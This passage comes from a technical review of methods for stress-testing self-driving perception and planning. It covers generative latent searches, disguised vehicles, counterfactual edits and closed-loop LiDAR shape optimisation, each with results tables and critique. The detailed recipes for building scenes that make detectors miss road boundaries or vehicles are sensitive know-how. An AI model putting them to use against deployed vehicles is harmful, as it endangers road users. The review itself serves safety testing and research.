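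The trained network takes 7.3 seconds to edit each COCO image for Faster R-CNN and 8.2 for ViTDet, compared with 21.8 for AdvCAM and 33 to 34 for Diff-PGD. These times exclude training, which took 27,000 to 35,000 steps on two graphics cards for each COCO version. On 400 test images, the faster editing saves 1.5 to 3 hours, which is probably less than the training time. The method is worthwhile for large test sets or for making training images.

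### Searching the latent of a driving scene

MIRAGE, the method in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses driving data. It targets MapTR, a 2023 network that turns images from six cameras into a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. If MapTR leaves out a boundary, the planner may route the car across it.

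The main danger for the test is that the generator might change the road. MIRAGE uses MagicDrive, a street-scene generator that takes the true road map as an input, so the edited scene should have the same lanes as the original. The search also adds only enough noise for the last 6 of 20 denoising steps, which leaves most buildings and vehicles where they were. No value in the latent may change by more than 0.5. The CLIP loss favours images that match "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface" and penalises distorted cars, warped buildings and unnatural skies. Wang, Song and colleagues also tried searching over the encoded text prompt, but this tended to change the whole scene.

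Each search takes 30 PGD steps using MapTR's gradients. One version tries to remove boundaries by lowering MapTR's confidence and scattering the points in its boundary lines. The other tries to inject a boundary across the road, for example 6 metres ahead of the car. The baselines are PGD noise applied directly to the pixels and AdvPatch, which places small optimised patches beside the road. Each version was tested on its own 100 nuScenes scenes, averaging about 8.1 detected boundaries per scene for removal and 9.0 for injection.

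| Goal and method | Change in boundaries per scene | Planned path leaves the road (%) | False stop or large swerve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, pixel noise | −5.9 | 55 | 34 |
| Removal, AdvPatch | −1.6 | 39 | 20 |
| Removal, MIRAGE | −4.7 | 52 | 33 |
| Injection, pixel noise | −1.8 | 11 | 25 |
| Injection, AdvPatch | −0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Injection, MIRAGE | +1.9 | 15 | 33 |

MIRAGE removed 57.7% of the boundaries, fewer than pixel noise did, but it was the only method that added any. The last two columns come from running A*, a standard path-search algorithm, on the map that MapTR produced. Wang, Song and colleagues also say that boundary removal corrupted 96% of planned trajectories, but that figure counts every path whose cost rose at all. The share of paths that leave the road is more informative, because in the injection test AdvPatch "corrupted" 87% of the paths while barely changing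 the number of boundaries.

They then gave the edited images to VAD, a network that plans directly from camera images, without using its gradients. After boundary removal, VAD's planned path moved by 0.54 metres on average, slightly more than the 0.46 metres for both baselines. With injected boundaries, all three methods moved the path by about 0.45 metres.

Shadows and wet roads probably didn't cause most of these failures. MIRAGE removed 57.7% of the boundaries both with and without the CLIP loss for shadows. In a trial on three scenes, where each latent value could change by at most 0.08, MapTR still lost 45.5% of its detections. The image quality reported for that trial corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 2 levels out of 255, which is too small to look like a shadow.

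Redrawing itself could have caused the loss instead, since the paper gives no result for scenes that MagicDrive redraws without a search. But when the search aimed to add boundaries, their number rose even at the 0.08 limit, so redrawing alone probably doesn't remove nearly half of them. More likely, MapTR is sensitive to slight changes that a latent search can find. These changes differ from ordinary pixel noise. At the full limit of 0.5, a median filter, which smooths out isolated odd pixels, restored only 36% of the boundaries that MIRAGE removed, compared with 81% of those removed by pixel noise.

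The label may also be wrong, because the generator might paint over a faint kerb, in which case MapTR is right to leave it out. Giving the generator the true map makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Two vision-language models rated 80% and 84% of the removal and injection images as realistic, but a road can look realistic without its kerb. For *DILLEMA* (2025), people checked diffusion edits of driving images and found that the road had survived in 98.9% of the cases on which they agreed. The figure for pedestrians was 84.6% (11 of 13). The road result is encouraging for roads in general, but less so for faint markings, which a person asked about "the road" might not examine.

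### Changing the noise around an unchanged car

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, kept the vehicle and replaced everything else. In their method, AUTHENTICATION, a segmentation model outlines the car, and a Stable Diffusion inpainting model fills in the rest of the picture from a prompt such as an autumn scene with foggy skies. The search adjusts the noise ε to raise the loss L of a detector such as Faster R-CNN:

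ε_new = ε + α · (∂L/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂ε)

Here z_t is the partly denoised latent and α is the step size. Multiplying the two derivatives shows how a small change in the noise affects the detector's loss.

A search like this can push the noise outside the range the denoising network has learned to handle. *InitNO* (2024), a method for general image generation, addresses this by adjusting the mean and spread of the starting noise and penalising departures from a standard normal distribution. Zarei and colleagues describe no such constraint on the noise, but they report that some of their images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects.

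Only 6.58% of the generated images made the detector fail. In a sample of 76 generated car images, the detector's average confidence in the car was still 0.91. Without a failure rate for scenes generated from the same prompts with ordinary noise, we can't tell whether the search found more failures than chance would have.

Zarei and colleagues examined 81 car images that caused failures. The detector missed the car in 46 images, reported an object that wasn't there in 27 and misclassified the car in 24. Some images had more than one error. Fog, rain and low contrast were common in the images where it missed the car. In one typical misclassification, a strip of road visible behind the car's roof made the detector report a truck.

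### Does the failure belong to the car or to its surroundings?

The new surroundings may not cause every failure, even though the car's pixels stay the same. To test this, Zarei and colleagues recoloured the car in a failing image, and the detector still failed when the car was red or blue. It also still failed when they changed the season to winter in another image. Because the failures persisted, neither test identifies the cause. The car also keeps the light of its original photograph, so a night scene can contain a car lit by the midday sun, and this mismatch may itself confuse the detector.

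Earlier work suggests that classifiers rely on an object's surroundings more than detectors do. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that a well-chosen background could fool ImageNet classifiers on 87.5% of images. *ObjectCompose* (2024) repaints backgrounds with a diffusion model and reports large drops in performance across several kinds of vision model. In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), by contrast, replacing the background barely changed the detector's confidence in an object. Detectors learn from boxes that mark where each object is, which probably teaches them to rely less on the rest of the picture.

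The detector result is limited, though, because the researchers kept only the object in each image that the detector was most confident about, and the detector relies least on context to recognise such an object. Surroundings may matter mainly when the object is hard to recognise, like a car in fog or Shetty and colleagues' whitened dog among sheep.

The disguised vehicles give clearer evidence of the opposite, because most of their detection failures persist when the background changes. Fang and colleagues took two vehicles from each of five types of scene and placed them in five new backgrounds of the same type, including some with different weather or seasons. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 99.5 with the ordinary vehicles and 38.2 with the disguised ones. A tester could apply the same idea to AUTHENTICATION by putting other cars into the scenes where detection failed. If the detector misses those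 too, the scene is causing the failure.

### Fixed parts, labels and costs

| | Fang and colleagues | MIRAGE | AUTHENTICATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering point | Weights | Latent | Noise |
| What stays fixed | Background, and roughly the vehicle's shape and shading | Road map given to the generator, and roughly the rest of the scene | The car, truck or drone |
| What supplies the label | Annotations of the original photographs | MapTR's output on the original images | The known class of the object that was kept |
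| Cost | Training for each detector, then 7 to 8 seconds per COCO image | About 8 minutes per six-camera scene on two A100 graphics cards | Not reported |

MIRAGE has the weakest reference because it counts changes from what MapTR detected before the edit. MapTR makes many mistakes on unedited images, missing at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of nuScenes test samples. If an edit makes a wrongly detected boundary disappear, MIRAGE counts this as a successful removal, although the map has improved.

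AUTHENTICATION has the most certain label for the car but no label for anything else. The generator may add a sign or another vehicle to the new surroundings, and a detector that reports it would be right. Some of the 27 hallucinations could be correct detections of such objects, so missed cars are more reliable evidence of detector errors than extra objects are.

### When people can't see the vehicle either

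The original annotations of the disguised vehicles are still correct in that a car painted like grass is still a car. But the method rewards resemblance to the background, which makes the vehicles harder for people to see too. Shetty and colleagues limited each object's appearance to a mix of real objects of its class, whereas this network can make a car look unlike any on the road.

Guo, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *GANmouflage*, measured how well such textures hide objects from people. They trained a network to texture 3D objects to match a scene from several viewpoints, then asked people recruited online to find and click on the object. People clicked in the wrong place for 54% of the camouflaged cubes, compared with 16% of cubes coloured by averaging the photographs. The median time to click was 6.1 seconds instead of 3.0, even though people knew that an object was hidden. A car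 at 50 km/h travels about 85 metres in 6.1 seconds.

Fang and colleagues' style loss pulls the vehicle towards the average features of its reference area. This resembles a theory of animal camouflage. According to *Optimal background matching camouflage* (Michalis, Scott-Samuel and colleagues, 2017), the most probable sample of the background should, on average, hide an animal best.

A large fall in AP can therefore leave only a modest gap between the detector and a person. Suppose a detector finds 90% of ordinary vehicles and 20% of disguised ones, while people at a glance find 95% and 40%. The detector's rate falls by 70 percentage points, but its gap with people grows only from 5 points to 20. In the human study of these disguises, participants chose the one that best matched its surroundings, so the real detection rates for people weren't measured.

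On COCO, AP50 fell by about 20 points when the network only restyled the vehicles to imitate the reference area, and by about another 50 after it was trained against a detector. Much of the second drop may reflect weaknesses that people don't share, because the colour loss kept the vehicles close to their first-stage colours. But the multimodal models, which weren't used in training, also failed to detect most of the vehicles.

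Disguised vehicles that people still spot at a glance are the most useful cases for finding faults in a camera detector. Missing a vehicle is dangerous even if a driver would have missed it too, and a car with LiDAR should be expected to do better than a driver.

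## Minimal edits that explain a driving model's decision

Besides searching for appearances that make perception fail, a tester can start from a decision and look for what it depended on. Suppose a driving model takes a street photograph and outputs "stop". The tester looks for the smallest visible change to the scene that would turn the output into "go". Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual explanation. If changing only the traffic light from red to green does this, the model was probably using the light. The model has a fault if a green gleam on a shop front has the same effect.

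Most of the driving studies explain classifiers that take one image and output "go" or "stop". These classifiers don't output bounding boxes or a list of detected objects, so a flipped decision is not the same as a missed detection.

### A decision term and a distance term

Write z₀ for the latent code of the original scene, M for the driving model and y′ for the opposite decision. The search is:

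minimise L_decision( M(G(z)), y′ ) + λ L_dist( z, z₀ ) over z

L_decision is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y′. L_dist grows as the code moves away from z₀, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes larger edits.

Suppose one edit moves the code by a squared distance of 1 and raises the probability of "go" from 0.1 to 0.6. Another moves it by a squared distance of 4 and raises the probability to 0.95. With λ at 0.3, the totals are 0.51 + 0.30 = 0.81 and 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25, so the search selects the smaller edit. A worst-case search with a cap that allows both would select the larger one, because distance within the cap adds no penalty.

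The sum only approximates "the smallest change that flips the decision". It keeps improving as confidence in the new decision rises after the flip, and if λ is too high, the edit with the best total may not flip the decision.

A counterfactual search, unlike a worst-case search, can make edits that change the correct label. If it turns a red light green, for example, a model that then outputs "go" is working properly. The search can find what the decision depends on, but a person has to judge whether the decision should depend on it.

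Without a generator, the same formula would mostly produce pixel noise. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the change means to people.

### One style code for each kind of region

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this search to whole driving scenes. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building. An encoder then computes one style code per class, and a GAN called SEAN redraws the scene from the class map and the codes. The search changes only the codes, so every object keeps its place and outline.

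Jacob and colleagues tested a classifier that chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". It was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 scenes from the BDD100k family, each labelled with the possible actions. After 100 gradient steps per image, they had flipped more than 99.5% of the classifier's decisions. Typical edits changed the colour of traffic lights or switched a leading car's brake lights on or off.

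A user can also restrict the search to chosen classes. In one scene, the unrestricted edit turned the light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. Worryingly, changing only the traffic light flipped the decision to "go", although a stopped car still blocked the way. When the search could change only buildings, green gleams on the facades flipped some decisions to "go" and red ones flipped others to "stop". Jacob and colleagues show these as examples and don't report how often they occurred.

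Another test of the method, on faces only, used three classifiers trained to judge whether a person was young. One saw only the top of the picture, one the middle and one the bottom, so the part each could use was known in advance. The edits changed hats and hair most for the top classifier; noses, glasses and eyes most for the middle one; and necks and clothing most for the bottom one.

Each class has only one code, so all cars in a scene share a style, and the search can't switch off one car's brake lights without affecting the others. It also can't move, add or remove anything.

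### Scenes made of movable objects

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, removed both limits with BlobGAN, a generator that represents a scene as a set of blobs, in this case 40. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, aspect ratio and rotation, and a style code of 256 numbers. If a blob's size drops below zero, the object it represents disappears. Without any labels, some blobs come to represent the car ahead during training, and others represent cars on the right or the road.

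OCTET's distance term adds up the absolute changes in every blob's position and style, whereas STEEX's adds up squared changes. Changing one number by 1 adds 1 to either distance. Spreading that change over ten numbers, 0.1 each, still adds 1 to OCTET's distance but only 0.1 to STEEX's. STEEX's distance therefore favours many slight changes, while OCTET's makes it easier for most of the scene to stay unchanged.

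The model under test predicted separately, yes or no, whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. With a low enough λ, the search flipped about 99% or more of the decisions for each action. The search changed the left-turn decision by moving parked cars closer on that side or adding a double line to the road. In another scene, adding a second vehicle with its brake lights on made the model predict "stop", which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

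OCTET's supplement also reports a test of redrawing each scene without editing it, a control missing from the photograph tests by Shetty and colleagues and by Gou and colleagues. The model kept its decision on 91.3% of the redrawn images. In the other 8.7%, redrawing alone changed the decision, so some of the successful flips may have needed no edit. Zemni and colleagues reached 91.3% by also matching the model's internal features when they searched for each image's code. Without that step, the model kept its decision on only 73.0% of the images.

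Most of the visible difference between a photograph and its counterfactual also comes from redrawing the photograph. Zemni and colleagues say that the search adds little to the perceptual distance from the original. A person comparing the two therefore has to find the meaningful change in a scene where almost everything looks slightly different.

### Whether people could find a planted bias

Zemni and colleagues tested this with 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning. They trained a deliberately flawed "turn right" classifier, whose decisions were affected by cars on the left as well as cars on the right. Each volunteer saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw a counterfactual for each image. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images, without counterfactuals, and described in writing what they had noticed.

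| Group | People | Correct predictions (%) | Mentioned the left side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw counterfactuals | 20 | 70 | 65 |
| Saw only images and decisions | 20 | 52.5 | 0 |

The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so people relying on ordinary road sense would score about 50%, close to the control group's result. The gap in prediction scores is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0028). More strikingly, 13 of the 20 people with counterfactuals noticed the bias, and nobody else did.

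This is good evidence that the pictures can help people debug a model. But the control group got no explanation, so the study can't show that counterfactuals work better than, for example, a heat map of important pixels. The planted flaw also suited the generator, which can move and add cars, while STEEX can do neither. A flaw involving something the blobs represent badly would be harder to find. Even with a suitable generator, seven of the 20 people missed the planted flaw.

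### Flip rates, image quality and the size of the edit

Later methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model. DiME steers the denoising with the classifier's gradients. ACE (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*) runs PGD on the pixels, but uses a diffusion model to filter noise out of each image before the classifier sees it. It then restores the original pixels outside the region that changed most.

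TIME, which the same group introduced in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), needs only the classifier's outputs. It teaches Stable Diffusion one new "word" for images that the classifier labels "stop" and another for those it labels "go". It then converts a photograph to noise using one word and converts the noise back to a picture using the other.

All the methods in the table explained a go-or-stop classifier on BDD100k. FID measures how far the features of the edited pictures, as a set, are from those of real pictures, and lower is better. Split FID compares the edited pictures with originals other than the ones they were made from. Similarity compares each edited picture with its original, and identical pictures score 1.

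| Method | Decisions flipped (%) | FID | Split FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5 | 58.8 | – | – |
| DiME | 90.5 | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.95 |
| ACE, absolute distance | 99.9 | 1.02 | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| ACE, squared distance | 99.9 | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.99 |
| TIME | 81.8 | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.77 |

STEEX flips almost every decision, but its images are much less realistic than those of DiME or ACE. This is probably due more to how its generator redraws scenes than to the edits. When Zemni and colleagues had the generator redraw scenes without any edits, the FID was 60.2, about the same as the 58.8 for the counterfactuals.

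TIME changes the whole scene, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the decision. In one example, the decision changed from "stop" to "go" after the edit removed the red lights and added motion blur. The classifier may have learned to use blur, since photographs from a moving car are often blurred, but the edit also changed the lights, so this example doesn't show whether the blur mattered.

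ACE looks best by every measure, partly because most of each edited picture is the original photograph. In a test on faces, ACE's FID was 3.21, but without the step that restores the original pixels it rose to 26.1, worse than TIME's 10.98. Split FID reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because most of the pixels are still real. ACE's edits are also very small, often just a change to the red lights. Jeanneret and colleagues consider such edits accurate but too constrained to reveal much else about the model.

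The comparison also isn't entirely even. ACE's developers tuned DiME for driving scenes themselves and could not get it above 90.5%. FID depends on the number of images, and the test counted only successful flips, so TIME's figure is less comparable.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with a version of DiME that, at each step, changes only the tenth of the image where the classifier's gradients are largest. This version flipped every decision, with an FID of 3.19 and a similarity of 0.99. Like the earlier studies, it explains a go-or-stop classifier, whose weights it reuses from previous work. Guo, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a set of correct counterfactual explanations to check the results against.

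### What a flipped decision proves

A successful edit proves only that its changes together affect the model's output. In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) use a GAN that concentrates its edits on the pixels that most affect the classifier, because they argue that letting users choose regions may miss the smallest edit. To change one decision from "stop" to "go", the GAN faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. They infer that the model responds to a clear junction and a green light, but it may respond to only one of these.

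Separate codes make it possible to check. If an edit changes the traffic light and the brake lights, a tester can apply each change alone. If the light is enough by itself, the model relies on it in that scene, though the brake lights might be enough by themselves too. But changing only the light's code doesn't isolate its colour, because the same code also controls brightness and texture. The conclusion can only be as specific as the latent space allows. (VATLD's ranking of latent dimensions has the same limit.)

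Which edit counts as smallest also depends on the generator. Jacob and colleagues note that style codes for different classes can have different scales, so their distances are not directly comparable. If a large visible change to a building needs only a small step in its code, the search may change the building before the traffic light. A tester could reduce this effect by dividing each code's change by that code's usual variation, as VATLD's robustness score does.

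A simulator can isolate one property more cleanly. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses CARLA to make sets of traffic images that differ in only one visual concept, because no existing dataset offered them. One could use a counterfactual search to find a possible cause of a model's decision, then test it in a simulator.

*GIFT* (Zablocki et al., 2026) automates a similar process. It collects counterfactuals for many images, uses language models to turn them into general hypotheses in words, and then edits images to measure whether each proposed cause changes the classifier's decisions. Its tests include BDD driving scenes. The added check matters because flipping the decision on one image is weak evidence of how the model behaves on others.

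None of this shows that a detector would miss the edited object. A go-or-stop classifier might give the wrong answer because it missed a red light, or because it detected the light but gave more weight to an empty road. A detector might find the light in both pictures. The OCTET result closest to perception comes from a segmentation network that marks the drivable part of the road. Zemni and colleagues changed the desired output by hand and searched for a scene that would produce it. The edits suggested that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line. Zemni and colleagues give only examples of these edits, without a success rate.

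The formula would also work for a detector if the decision term were the detector's confidence in one box, but the edited object would then have to keep its original class.

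## Closed-loop simulation of the whole driving system

A detector can miss a car in one frame without affecting how the vehicle drives. Sensors usually deliver a new frame within a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If the detector finds the car ahead in the new frame, the planner has lost only a tenth of a second. Many systems also track objects between frames, so a single miss may never affect the planner. Missing the car for twenty frames in a row is far more serious, because the vehicle travels about 56 metres in those two seconds.

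Small errors can also add up. If a false detection makes the car brake briefly, it ends up a few metres further back than it would have been. Its sensors then capture the vehicle ahead from a different distance, so the next detections change too. An open-loop test can't show this, because its recording contains only what the sensors captured along the original route. The tests in Adv3D-NeRF and MIRAGE both have this limit, even though MIRAGE's edits pushed many planned paths off the road.

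A closed-loop sensor simulation generates new sensor data at every step from the car's current position. The driving software uses the data to set steering and acceleration, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats. A tester can put an edited object into the scene and measure how the car drives as well as what its detector misses.

### Image errors and driving errors

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier work and tested 32 of them, including noise, blur, drawn snow and colour changes. It first measured their effect on SegFormer, a segmentation network, using fixed images of virtual streets and scoring the IoU between the regions the network labelled and the true ones.

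They then applied the perturbations to the camera images of DAVE-2, a small end-to-end network that controls steering and speed, while it drove in two simulators. They tested each perturbation on ten roads at five strengths, for a total of 50 drives per simulator.

| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Drives completed in Udacity (%) | Drives completed in Donkey Car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
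| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96 | 100 |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100 | 98 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24 | 82 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 | 96 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90 | 52 |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and very dark pixels over the image, was one of the two worst perturbations for segmentation but rarely stopped the car from finishing. Snow hardly affected segmentation, but in the Udacity simulator the car left the road in 35 of 50 drives.

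SegFormer is not part of DAVE-2, so this is not a matched comparison, and the two networks may have different weaknesses. Results also differ between the simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to how each one models the car's movement. Finishing a drive is a coarse measure because a car can drive worse and still finish. With impulse noise in Udacity, the completed drives took 130 seconds on average instead of 97, and steering jitter rose from 2.8% to 11%.

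They left out edits made by generative models because the models they looked at distorted the scenes too much. Their results are therefore a reason to test the whole system, but they are not evidence about latent searches. To get that evidence, a tester has to score one system's perception and driving in the same drives.

### A vehicle's shape in five numbers

Adv3D-Waabi (Sarva et al., 2023) uses closed-loop simulation to search for vehicle shapes that disturb a LiDAR-based driving system. LiDAR records where its laser beams hit something and how strongly they reflect, but not paint colour, so a vehicle's shape largely determines how it appears to the scanner. Searching over shapes is therefore the LiDAR counterpart of repainting a car in a photograph.

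The shapes come from computer-aided design (CAD) models of sedans, sports cars, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks, all scaled to fit the same cube. The software converts each model to a signed distance field, a 100×100×100 grid of distances to the vehicle's surface, with negative values inside the body and positive values outside. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these grids vary most from vehicle to vehicle.

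Write Φ for a vehicle's grid, μ for the average grid and W for a matrix that holds the top three directions. The code z and the grid rebuilt from it are:

z = Wᵀ(Φ − μ)

Φ_new = Wz + μ

Suppose a grid point just above the boot of the average car has the value 0.10, so it is outside the body. If the first direction has the value −0.05 at that point, a code of (3, 0, 0) changes the total to 0.10 + 3 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The point is now inside the body, so the car has a higher tail. The standard marching cubes algorithm turns the boundary between negative and positive values into a surface.

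Two more numbers scale the vehicle's width and length by a factor of 0.8 to 1.3, so the search covers only five numbers. Sarva and colleagues found that adding more principal components captured finer detail but made blended shapes less realistic, because the minor components mostly describe features of individual vehicles. Leaving those components out means the search can't discover a failure caused by a ladder rack or an open tailgate.

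Each of the three PCA numbers must stay between its lowest and highest values among the CAD models. This keeps each number realistic on its own, but their combination may not be realistic. For example, if only vans have a high first number and only sports cars have a low second number, the search can still combine the two. A convex hull like that of Shetty and colleagues would exclude that combination. Sarva and colleagues report that some searches ended at shapes with artefacts or oblong wheels.

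### A cost for the drive and 100 tries

The simulator rebuilds real stretches of road. Waabi's vehicles drove through each place several times, and the software merged their LiDAR scans, removed everything that moved and turned the rest into surfaces. It then places vehicles on the road and traces each laser beam from the simulated scanner to whatever it hits.

Sarva and colleagues used 100 recordings from a US highway, each 20 seconds long, and measured the results over five-second simulated drives. In each scenario, the search changed the nearest vehicle in front of the car. The cost at each moment t is:

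C_t = ℓ_det + 0.1 ℓ_pred + 0.5 c_plan

The detection term ℓ_det rises when correct boxes fit less well or have lower confidence, and when false boxes have higher confidence. A correct box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes −0.72 before weighting. If a new shape lowers these to 0.6 and 0.5, the contribution rises by 0.42 to −0.30. The prediction term ℓ_pred measures how far the forecast paths of other vehicles are from their true paths. The planning term c_plan adds up the sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the car's planned path. The search looks for the shape that gives the highest total of these terms over the whole drive.

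Every try requires a complete simulated drive, so VATLD's 512 trials for a single gradient estimate would take far too much computation. The simulator and parts of many driving systems are also not differentiable. Sarva and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation with 100 tries per scenario. The first 11 tries provide the initial data for a statistical model called a Gaussian process. The model then gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty for every untried code, and the search next tries the code with the highest sum of the two. Suppose one code has a predicted cost of 5.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while another has 4.6 and 0.9. The sums are 5.2 and 5.5, so the search tries the second code, although its predicted cost is lower.

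### Shapes found in open loop and in closed loop

Sarva and colleagues ran the search twice to find out whether closed-loop simulation matters. In the open-loop search, the car followed its recorded route regardless of what its software planned. In the closed-loop search, the software drove the car. They then tested the shapes from both searches in closed loop.

The closed-loop simulations used two driving systems that share a planner. Autonomy-A detects separate objects and forecasts their paths. Autonomy-B predicts which patches of road will be occupied, without dividing them into objects. The perception score in the table is AP for Autonomy-A and the mAP of the occupancy map for Autonomy-B, so the two scores are not comparable. The last two columns describe the path the car actually drove.

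| System and shapes | Perception score (%) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-A, original | 88.2 | 0.194 | 0.331 |
| Autonomy-A, found in open loop | 88.3 | 0.207 | 0.337 |
| Autonomy-A, found in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.265 | 0.401 |
| Autonomy-B, original | 83.1 | 0.263 | 0.315 |
| Autonomy-B, found in open loop | 85.7 | 0.279 | 0.424 |
| Autonomy-B, found in closed loop | 78.8 | 0.308 | 0.431 |

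For Autonomy-A, the closed-loop shapes lowered AP by 8 points and raised jerk by 21%, but the open-loop shapes had almost no effect once the software was driving. This is probably because an open-loop search fits the shape to one fixed series of viewpoints, and the car no longer passes through them when it makes its own decisions. The traffic cone in AdvMTO similarly lost much of its effect when its distance or heading changed.

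Sarva and colleagues conclude that open-loop testing is not enough, but the Autonomy-B results support this less clearly. Although the perception score improved, shapes found in open loop raised jerk by 35%, nearly as much as the 37% for shapes found in closed loop. In a further test on one scenario, where the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of following their recorded paths, the open-loop shape lowered Autonomy-A's AP from 98.7 to 59.3, and the closed-loop shape to 52.1.

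The comparison is also biased towards the closed-loop search, which chose the best of 100 tries in the same drive used for the final score, while the open-loop search chose its shape under other conditions. Some of the gap may come from this selection alone. Testing both shapes in slightly different drives, for instance with another starting speed, would show how much.

All these results show discomfort and error rather than crashes. Sarva and colleagues did not include collisions in the search objective or use them to measure the results. They explain that collisions are too rare to guide a search well, and are hard to provoke on a highway without changing how other vehicles behave. An average jerk of 0.4 m/s³ means that acceleration changes by 0.4 m/s² over a second, which is still smooth driving, but an average can hide a moment of hard braking. In one example, a tiny city car in front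 made the software misjudge a vehicle behind, and the simulated truck braked hard.

Some lost detections are due to occlusion rather than a recognition failure. A vehicle stretched to 1.3 times its width hides more of the road behind it, and in several published examples the new shape partly hid vehicles from the scanner. Any LiDAR system would receive fewer points from those vehicles. Driving more cautiously behind a wider vehicle may even be correct.

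### When a lower AP leaves the ride unchanged

A smaller experiment with Autonomy-A gives better evidence on how perception errors relate to driving. On ten of the scenarios, Sarva and colleagues ran the search with only one part of the cost function at a time. For each scenario, they changed each of the three nearest vehicles in turn and kept the worst result. Acceleration and jerk in this experiment refer to the planned path.

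| What the search tried to worsen | AP (%) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original shapes) | 88.7 | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| Detection | 69.6 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Prediction | 83.1 | 0.254 | 0.412 |
| Planning | 86.7 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| All three | 75.4 | 0.411 | 0.410 |

The shapes that were worst for detection lowered AP by 19 points, but jerk rose by only 5% and sideways acceleration fell slightly. The shapes that were worst for planning lowered AP by 2 points and raised jerk by 48%. Ranking these vehicles by how much they lowered AP would have put the ones that most disturbed the drive near the bottom.

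Ten scenarios is a small sample, but a comparison of search methods in a single scenario gave a similar result. Grid search, random search and blend search all lowered AP from 98.7 to between 52 and 53, while jerk stayed at exactly 0.090. Perhaps the detector missed vehicles that were not in the car's way.

This makes the large AP drops in photograph tests weaker evidence of danger on the road. Those tests are still useful, because a miss that is harmless in one drive could matter in another. A vehicle that the detector misses two lanes away could be directly ahead a minute later.

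### Compared with free-form meshes and brute force

Earlier attacks on LiDAR detectors usually moved the vertices (corner points) of a 3D mesh directly. Sarva and colleagues tried this in one scenario with a mesh of 252 vertices, limiting how far each could move. The search then had 756 numbers to adjust instead of five. They measured realism by comparing the shapes, seen from above, with the whole set of CAD vehicles. Lower figures in the last column mean a closer match.

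| Search | AP (%) | Jerk (m/s³) | Difference from CAD vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shape | 98.7 | 0.090 | – |
| Vertices, up to 0.2 m | 98.7 | 0.090 | 0.285 |
| Vertices, up to 0.5 m | 80.2 | 0.090 | 0.688 |
| Vertices, up to 1 m | 46.6 | 0.163 | 0.796 |
| Five-number code | 50.3 | 0.111 | 0.175 |

Moving the mesh vertices freely by up to 1 metre lowered AP slightly more than changing the latent code, but the result no longer looked like a vehicle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mesh, because Bayesian optimisation works poorly with hundreds of variables, and a gradient-based search might have found smaller changes that were still effective. The realism measure also uses a view from above, which ignores height, so it would not detect an implausible roof. Still, changing the latent code lowered AP by a large amount and kept the shape much closer to real vehicles.

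The brute-force alternative is to try every vehicle in Waabi's library of 746. In what appears to be the same scenario, this took 146.6 GPU hours and lowered AP to 52.7, while Bayesian optimisation took 19.6 GPU hours and lowered it to 50.3. Bayesian optimisation was faster only because it ran fewer drives, since each drive took about 12 GPU minutes with either method. At 19.6 GPU hours per scenario, searching all 100 scenarios would take almost 2,000 GPU hours for each system.

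In the brute-force search, an existing vehicle model from the library lowered AP nearly as much as the best generated shape, so the failure in this scenario can't be just an artefact of blending shapes with PCA. The choice of search method mattered little, because the code has only five numbers and almost any sensible search will cover it. Blend search reached an AP of 52.4, also with 100 tries, and random search reached 52.4 with 500.

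### Shape searches with gradients

Gradients make it practical to search a much larger shape code if the tester has the detector's weights. *SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), developed at the robotaxi company Cruise, does this with DeepSDF, a neural network that takes a code of 256 numbers and a point in space and returns the signed distance from that point to the object's surface. *SHIFT3D* inserts a vehicle into a real LiDAR scan by following each beam from the scanner. If a beam hits the vehicle, the software moves that beam's point to where the beam first meets the surface.

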